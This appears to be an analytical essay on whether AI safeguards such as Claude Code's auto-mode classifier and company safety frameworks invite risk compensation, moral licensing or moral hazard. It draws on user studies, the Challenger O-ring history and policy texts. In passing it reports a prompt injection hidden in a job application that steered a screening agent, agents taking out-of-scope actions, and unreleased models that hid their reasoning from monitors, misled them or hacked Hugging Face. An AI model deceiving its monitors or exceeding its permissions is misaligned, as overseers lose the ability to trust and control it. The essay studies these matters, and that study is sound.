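Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how oversight of Claude Code differs with user experience, using data from before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

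Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from about 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

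Anthropic believes experienced users are shifting to more efficient oversight, in which they stop approving routine steps one by one and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, especially if 97% of the prompts are harmless.

The same numbers also fit a loss of vigilance. The most common reasons Anthropic found for interrupting an agent had little to do with danger. Users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. An interruption comes too late if the agent has already permanently deleted something.

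Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this drop as a sign of a better agent, but it also treats more frequent interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Since either trend can be interpreted favorably, neither can show whether people are overlooking dangerous actions. That would require knowing how many such actions the agent attempted and how many the user stopped.

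People who review code from AI agents can also become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. These reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviewing history and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

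Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments. But a reviewer who finds fewer mistakes has less to comment on, however carefully they read. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and all four main agents received updates that year.

### Could heavier use cancel the gain?

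Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to estimate how much compensation would cancel auto mode's benefit. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116:

910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8

If the average damage per command stays the same, total harm rises only if users' exposure to dangerous commands grows nearly eightfold.

The available figures suggest a much smaller increase. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, the classifier would let through 145 instead of 116, an offset of about 4%. If dangerous commands doubled because people let the agent run longer on bigger tasks, it would let through 232, an offset of about 15%.

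The break-even point depends heavily on what a user did before. The table assumes that the classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands, as it did in the test.

| Earlier habit | Dangerous commands let through, per 1,000 | Growth in exposure that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed all prompts | 1,000 | 9.1 times |
| Reviewed like the average tester | 864 | 7.8 times |
| Caught half of dangerous commands | 500 | 4.5 times |
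| Caught 95% of dangerous commands | 50 | None, since auto mode is already worse |

The type of command also matters. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. Even if a human reviewer would have approved all 24, exposure to such actions would need to reach only 1.8 times its original level to cancel the checker's safety gain.

Pull requests are a poor measure of exposure. One pull request may follow ten commands or a thousand, and a user who trusts the classifier may give the agent access to a production system that they would previously have withheld. That access would also make the damage more severe. If the average damage doubled, the break-even point for the average tester would fall from 7.8 to 3.9. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 25% compares the same people before and after they switched to auto mode. People who chose it while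 it was optional may already have been more productive.

Data from real sessions come closer to measuring total harm. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison already allows for auto mode sessions being longer, because it counts harmful sessions rather than harmful commands.

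The ratio here is about 2.6, compared with 7.8 in the experiment. Risk compensation could explain the difference, since the ratio would shrink this much if auto mode sessions contained about three times as many dangerous attempts as manual ones. It would also shrink if developers protected their own projects better than the testers protected a practice environment, or if the classifier did worse on real commands. Anthropic did not report how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, harmful sessions would be more common in auto mode overall.

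To measure the offset, Anthropic would have to publish how many dangerous commands the agent attempts per user, and how severe they are, before and after the switch to auto mode. Auto mode became the default for Individual and Team customers in August, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how each group's behavior changed to separate the effect of auto mode from differences between users.

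### Experiments with visible safeguards

A laboratory game gives more direct evidence of risk compensation. Players inflate a balloon on a screen and earn a little money with each pump, but lose it all if the balloon bursts before they stop. In one of the three experiments in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 51 students played with a system that could flash a warning when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. The warning appeared in 20%, 50% or 80% of rounds, and the students knew the percentage before each round.

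The students took more risk when the warnings were more reliable. On balloons that survived, they made an average of 32.5 pumps with the least reliable system and 37.4 with the most reliable one. The number of burst balloons didn't change significantly, so the students seem to have used the better warnings to earn more money rather than to burst fewer balloons. The extra risk looks like it offset close to 100% of the safety benefit, but taking it was sensible, because a player warned at the halfway point can also work out how much further they can go.

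Automation had the opposite effect in another experiment. When a computer pumped the balloons and 55 students only had to stop it, they stopped after an average of 14.8 pumps, compared with 17.0 when they pumped by hand, and they burst fewer balloons. Chen and Zhang link the difference to a weaker feeling of control. In auto mode, the agent acts by itself and a safeguard watches for danger. Because this combines both changes, these results don't predict whether its users will become bolder or more cautious.

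Visible warnings can make people check more. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with AI agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a job application manipulated the agent screening candidates. Each participant saw a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that stopped their work when the agent's output looked suspicious. The share who noticed anything unusual was 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert.

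People who missed the attack, however, often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. Some said the warnings had made them feel safer, which was false confidence because the warnings had failed to protect them. Every participant saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more or less careful without one. Li and colleagues also report the group sizes inconsistently, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

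*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of automated permission checks. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

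People who decided everything themselves approved 40.3% of the excessive actions, and people with the automated check approved 46.1%. Risk compensation or over-reliance would predict a difference in this direction, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. People with the check also answered fewer prompts, so they should have been more careful if fatigue had mattered much in such a short session.

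The rule-writers blocked the fewest excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided everything and 54% for those with the automated check. They could choose to allow each kind of action, forbid it or be asked about it, and they chose to be asked in 81% of their rules. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger, although Yan could not establish why they approved so many. They felt about as much in control as the other two groups.

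## Studies of moral licensing and moral hazard in organizations

Like the rule-writers in Yan's experiment, a company that has spent heavily on safety might relax because it feels it has already done its part (moral licensing). It might also take more risk because other people would bear much of the harm (moral hazard).

Suppose an AI company spends a year building safeguards against biological weapons, then cuts its cyberattack testing short to meet a launch date. If the managers feel that the year's work has earned them some leeway, this is moral licensing. If they cut the testing short because people outside the company would suffer most of the damage from an attack, it is moral hazard, and they would probably have done the same without the biological safeguards. It is risk compensation only if they think those safeguards also make a cyberattack less likely or less harmful.

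Visible safety work can make moral hazard worse. A company that would bear little of the harm from an accident may hold back a release because customers, investors or the government might object. Safeguards that reassure these people remove that restraint, even if the managers know how weak the safeguards are.

### Experiments on moral licensing

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) began this research. In one experiment, some Princeton students judged five blunt statements, such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. The students then imagined hiring someone to negotiate with building contractors, and rated whether the job suited a man or a woman on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher scores favored a man. Students who had judged the blunt statements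 averaged 4.8, compared with 4.3 for the milder statements and 4.5 for a group that judged none. This difference appeared only among the men.

In another experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The best-qualified applicant was a white man for some students, and a white woman or a Black man for others. Students who had the chance to choose the woman or the Black man were then more inclined to say that a different job suited a man or a white person (4.8 compared with 4.4).

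A final experiment, with 30 students, tested whether people were protecting their reputation. The effect persisted when the second question came from an experimenter who didn't know about the earlier choice. Monin and Miller concluded that people were partly reassuring themselves, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about ten students.

Later researchers looked for licensing in charity, cheating and shopping. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated that the licensing and control groups differed by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done something good would behave worse than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

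The moral licensing studies that Blanken and colleagues reviewed had an average of 81 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size would detect the average effect (d = 0.31) only about 28% of the time, so many studies should have found no significant effect. If researchers left those studies unpublished, the average effect would be too high. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

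Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for unpublished studies in two ways. One method uses the relationship between a study's precision and its result to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave an effect of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other method, which estimates how likely researchers are to publish a result that isn't statistically significant, gave 0.18. They thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high. A replication of Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 participants had found an effect of 0.15.

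More recent replications have been less favorable. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08) and opposite to the prediction for gender (−0.50 to −0.38). *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024) called this a "resounding non-replication". Štěpán Bahník, a reviewer of the study, suggested that participants might understand the experiment differently than they did twenty years ago. Students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing the Black or female applicant despite their race or sex, while people now may feel they are choosing them because of it.

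In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew studies at random from the literature and reran them online with 2.5 times as many participants, testing 25 findings in all. Licensing had appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only 8% of the replications, a drop that a problem with one experiment wouldn't explain. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, with one good act leading to another, and 72% showed no significant effect.

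Online studies may be poorly suited to detecting moral licensing. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, found a much larger effect when participants were observed (0.65) than when they were not (0.13). After correction for publication bias, there was moderate evidence for licensing only when participants were explicitly observed. If that is right, people relax once they have impressed an audience, which could apply to AI companies because they have an audience too. But the estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 effects with 546 people, and the observed and unobserved experiments may have differed in other ways.

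Even if real, an effect of 0.15 would be small in practice. If it carried over to release decisions, which nobody has shown, a manager who would normally approve half of borderline releases would approve about 56%. Few of these experiments involved physical danger, and none of those described here tested whether people who had invested in a safeguard would accept more risk.

### Responsible companies that behave badly

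Corporate social responsibility includes charitable giving, cutting pollution and treating workers well. In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) argued that it gives leaders moral credit, which then leads them to treat people less ethically. They found that companies that had behaved responsibly were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards, especially if their chief executives tried to project a moral image, as Nealon reported for the University of California.

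Moral licensing predicts this pattern, but there are other explanations. A company that expects trouble may build up its reputation in advance. A prominent company may attract both more praise for its good conduct and more investigation of its bad conduct. Because the study didn't randomly assign companies to behave responsibly, it can't establish that their good conduct caused the bad conduct.

Famous scandals are even weaker evidence of moral licensing. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* notes that Volkswagen publicized its efforts to make its cars greener before its emissions scandal, and that Enron's chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed. Wanting to sell cars is a simpler explanation for Volkswagen's publicity. Many executives also give generously and never commit fraud, so a list of scandals can't show whether philanthropy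 makes fraud more likely.

In a field experiment reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people to do real work and varied whether the firm practiced social responsibility. When it did, the share of workers who shirked their main duties rose by 24% in relative terms. For example, if 25 in every 100 workers would have shirked anyway, about 31 would do so at the responsible firm. List and Momeni found that the pattern across versions of the experiment fitted a model of moral licensing.

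The experiment is relevant to AI because the workers relaxed in response to something their employer had done. Engineers at a company known for its safety work might feel that they were already doing good by working there, and then skimp on a tedious test. However, shirking is very different from deciding to release a dangerous product, and other research on employees suggests the opposite effect. In a survey study of full-time American workers, Burbano and Chiles (2018) found that social responsibility made people less likely to say they would lie to their employer, because they felt a stronger moral obligation to it. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behavior List and Momeni observed, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that a good employer makes its staff careless.

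### The space shuttle's backup O-ring

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Sagan attributed the launch decision to overcompensation. The decision is unusually well documented because a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers published much of the engineering record later that year.

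Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it. If gas got past it, the backup O-ring was supposed to seal the gap in the same way. The Titan rocket had a similar joint with only one O-ring, so the shuttle's version looked safer.

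A 1977 test showed that pressure bent the metal parts away from each other, opening the gap that the O-rings had to fill. The bending affected both O-rings, so it could stop the backup from sealing as well as the primary. Cold weather also affected both, by stiffening them.

| Date | What happened at the joint | What NASA or Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Tests had already shown that it opened under pressure | NASA rated it 1R, meaning that it had a backup |
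| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | Flights continued |
| December 1982 | Further tests had shown that the backup might not seal once the joint opened | NASA changed the rating to 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, it waived its requirement for a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged another primary O-ring | Engineers calculated that damage could not exceed 0.090 inches. An O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, so they accepted the damage |
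| January 1985 | After a cold night, soot showed that gas had got past primary O-rings | The next review called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" |
| January 27, 1986 | Engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F | Thiokol's managers overruled them, arguing that the backup would seal if the primary did not |

NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup in 1982, yet people at NASA and Thiokol used it to justify flying in 1985 and again on the night before the accident. Some documents still listed the joint as 1R. Many engineers and managers believed the new rating applied only to the worst combination of badly fitting parts. They also expected any failure of the primary O-ring to happen at the very start of ignition, before the joint had opened far. In August 1985, Thiokol estimated the backup would probably work during the first 0.17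 seconds and probably wouldn't after 0.33 seconds.

This belief had some basis. In April 1985, gas burned through the primary O-ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, and damaged the backup, but the backup held. NASA formally restricted launches, then repeatedly waived the restriction. People could take the incident as proof that backups worked or as a warning that primary O-rings were unreliable.

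The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to officials treating partial damage as evidence of a safety margin. Gas had eroded one O-ring a third of the way to its center, and because an O-ring failed in tests only when cut all the way to the center, officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the O-rings weren't supposed to erode at all. Erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no basis for predicting how deep the erosion would go next time.

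In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed safety rules before the Challenger accident. She had expected to find that they had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule. She described a cycle in which engineers found unexpected damage, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it, found a reason to accept it and launched again. Each successful flight made the damage seem normal, and engineers judged the next anomaly against this new standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

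On Vaughan's account of the Challenger decision, the engineers kept analyzing the booster joint, and their false confidence grew out of that scrutiny. The joint's backup gave people at NASA and Thiokol a reason to accept what they found. This is a problem for the claim that organizations simply look less hard at a safeguard that has a backup. The decision also wasn't a case of moral licensing, since nobody needed to feel entitled to a lapse, or a deliberate gamble with other people's lives.

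Moral hazard may still have contributed. The astronauts bore the greatest risk, and neither they nor the most senior officials who approved the launch knew that Thiokol's engineers had first advised against it. Thiokol's managers faced pressure from NASA, their most important customer on the project. But NASA and Thiokol also had a great deal to lose from an accident. This one grounded the shuttle for 32 months, so even a purely selfish manager who understood the danger would have had good reason to wait.

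A single accident can't show how often backups lead to this kind of reasoning, or whether NASA would have grounded the shuttle in 1981 if the joint had been sealed by only one O-ring. NASA might have accepted the same damage for some other reason.

### Who gains from an AI release and who can stop it

No published study appears to have measured moral licensing or moral hazard inside an AI developer. However, there is evidence about the incentives and how some employees see them.

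The company, its investors and employees who own shares gain from a successful release. Customers gain too, so a company that holds a model back may lose them to a rival. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported on September 2 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic had just updated its Fable and Mythos models, partly in response to customers' complaints about their cost and about a model that refused too much.

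If a release goes badly, the company may lose customers, face lawsuits or collapse, but it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion of damage. Even if courts take everything it owns, other people bear three quarters of the loss. The company therefore has too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, even though it has a strong incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident.

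Executives, who answer to a board, normally decide whether to release a model. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 that a safety committee of its controlling nonprofit could halt a release. Governments can also apply pressure. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. Employees can object, talk to reporters or resign, but they usually can't stop a release on their own. Most of the people an accident would harm have no say in the decision.

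These incentives make moral hazard likely, but the companies have sometimes held back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on August 14 that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks and had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it was one of many exploratory models never meant for release, so withholding it may reflect ordinary research practice more than caution. OpenAI was also slowing the release of Astra at the time.

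Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work. Anthropic did not follow, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. The argument for flying with a damaged O-ring also cited a safeguard as the reason for not stopping. NASA's own tests had cast doubt on that safeguard, the backup O-ring, whereas Anthropic may still be right, depending on how well its guardrails work. In either case, Anthropic used safeguards to justify carrying on, which is the behavior that worries critics of layered safeguards.

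In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had resigned and written that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race. His account of OpenAI is closer to false confidence and his account of Anthropic is about competition, so neither describes moral licensing.

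*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, gave a broader account, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models were hard to contain in tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, or even whether to train new ones. Some feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives did not understand how serious the risks had become.

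OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Most of the sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article can't establish how many employees share these fears. It does show that some people close to the safeguards have little confidence in them, which contradicts the claim that everyone overestimates the protection. The fear about profits is a suspicion of moral hazard from people well placed to notice it. Those who own shares would lose money if their warnings delayed a release. But the fear is largely about what executives will do, and Mills did not report any case of executives releasing a model that their own safety staff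 judged too dangerous.

Keeping the strongest models inside the companies would not remove the moral hazard, because a company can use an unreleased model to write code and speed up its research while outsiders bear some of the risk. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

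## Company policies that exchange safeguards for permission to release

A company can limit its executives' freedom to risk other people's safety by publishing rules before it has a profitable but dangerous model to release. These rules, called a safety framework, set out which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had frameworks, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

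### Brake or license

Frameworks consist of if-then rules. Anthropic's, for example, requires classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the model if the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

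The effect of a rule that allows release once safeguards are in place depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose the required safeguards stop 95% of 1,000 attempts to misuse a model. If the company would have released the model unprotected, the rule cuts the number of successful attempts from 1,000 to 50. If the company would have kept the model back but releases it after meeting the requirements, the number rises from 0 to 50. Either outcome could occur under the same published text, even if the company follows it perfectly.

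A rule of "no release without safeguards" doesn't imply that a company with the safeguards should release. But a list of requirements can change the argument inside a company. Once the list is complete, people who want to launch no longer have to justify an exception, so people who object have to find a reason that isn't on the list.

When it introduced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to speed up work on important safeguards by compelling itself to treat them as requirements for training and launching new models.

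### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which became stricter as models became more capable.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the commitment to pause. Replaced many fixed tests and lists of safeguards with broader standards. Allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones |
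| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next level in advance. Added new capability thresholds |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against any sophisticated insider |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the general commitment to pause. Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Introduced regular public reports on risk |
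| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research and the rules for risk reports |

Version 3.4 is now in force, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2.

Some of the early changes followed Anthropic's failure to meet its own requirements. The original policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) admits in its version history that it finished one round three days late. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic's plausible explanation was that the shorter deadline made teams test often instead of well. It also admits that its tests in one area weren't designed to leave the required sixfold margin before a model became dangerous. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

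The promise to define ASL-4 caused more of a dispute. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without fully defining the next level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was getting close to the next level. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's changelog, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. That is a reasonable objection to the old scheme, but Anthropic gave up the promise about two months before it would have had to keep it.

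Version 3.0 was a much larger retreat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic gave several reasons for abandoning this commitment. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Governments had moved slowly, and the most demanding security standard might be impossible for one company to meet. Capability tests were also ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials remained inconclusive, and newer models were available by the time the trials ended.

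Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered demanding requirements. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

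Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in only two situations. Both involve models it calls "highly capable", meaning they could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or are likely responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What version 3.4 requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
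| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until Anthropic's protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and can't show that the risk is contained | No delay, but Anthropic must still publish its assessment of the risk |

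One careless rival is therefore enough to remove the requirement to wait, as expected from the models of AI races. However, Anthropic kept some promises that don't depend on competitors, including its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also says it may pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

Williams and Freund at first criticized version 3.0, mostly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look. The commitment had always been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards and raises them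 if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start with strong ones and lower them if others fell short.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Better safeguards could lower a model's score, so OpenAI was already exchanging safeguards for permission to deploy or develop models that these limits would otherwise have blocked.

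The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets thresholds for capability instead. Before deployment, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. The 2023 rule also depended on judgment, since someone had to score the remaining risk, but it specified the score a model had to reach. A commentary on the new version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear how much assurance about misuse would be enough. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and then released it. Under the old scale, its safeguards would have had to lower the risk two levels, from critical to medium.

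OpenAI also began writing reports on how well its safeguards work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these reports follow a defense-in-depth strategy and inform deployment decisions. Overestimating the combined strength of the layers could therefore lead directly to a release.

The framework did slow OpenAI's work in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even outside training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many research tasks remained on hold until they met stricter security requirements, and that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it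 covered.

An if-then rule does nothing if the company overlooks the capability that should trigger it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the unreleased OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face during testing, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The company said it needed to go beyond its existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI still used the Critical threshold when it released Astra in September.

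Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new text still allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

### Clauses about competitors

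Of the thirteen frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed, at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk from competitors' models. The reasoning relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, blocking the same request on another model may achieve little.

Unlike risk compensation, lowering safeguards to match a rival is a response to the rival's poor protection. Both can occur if a company first uses strong safeguards to justify a wide release and later lowers them to match a rival.

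OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, conclude that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgments reliably. Anthropic struggled to tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know far less about a competitor's model. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret and so look less careful than they are. Even if a company gets both judgments right, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Accident risks add up across companies. Bad medical advice harms more people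 if more companies give it, and if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

Standards could then collapse suddenly. If several companies block 99% of attacks and one cuts its protection to 60%, the others could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the worst company, although their safeguards would miss 39 times as many attacks as before. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop. But a company could wrongly conclude that it had met this condition if it assumed that every attacker would use the weakest model anyway.

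Standards could also erode through a series of changes that each look minor, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog failing to notice its water heating up. If six companies each make one change that increases total risk by 5%, total risk rises by about 34%. If each makes two such changes, it rises by about 80%.

Williams and colleagues describe what these clauses allow, but don't report that any company has used them to lower its safeguards. They note that the same reasoning would sound odd in aviation, where a manufacturer could hardly ask a regulator for weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

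Anthropic's current policy makes a slow erosion of safeguards easier to notice but doesn't stop it. If industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead by citing its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what competitors already pose, it must explain how it compared itself with them. If that argument plays a major role in the company's report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report.

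### What each side predicted

When these policies first appeared, critics argued that they gave companies an excuse to keep building more powerful models. Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, objected in 2023 that they understated the risks and let companies promise more than they delivered. Defenders saw them as a way to specify when a company would pause and what would let it resume. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger called them "pauses done right" for this reason.

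The defenders were right that the policies would improve safeguards and spread. In its 2026 review, Anthropic found that trying to meet the ASL-3 standard had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea. Anthropic was judging itself, but it also admitted in the review that several of its other hopes had failed, which makes the favorable finding more believable.

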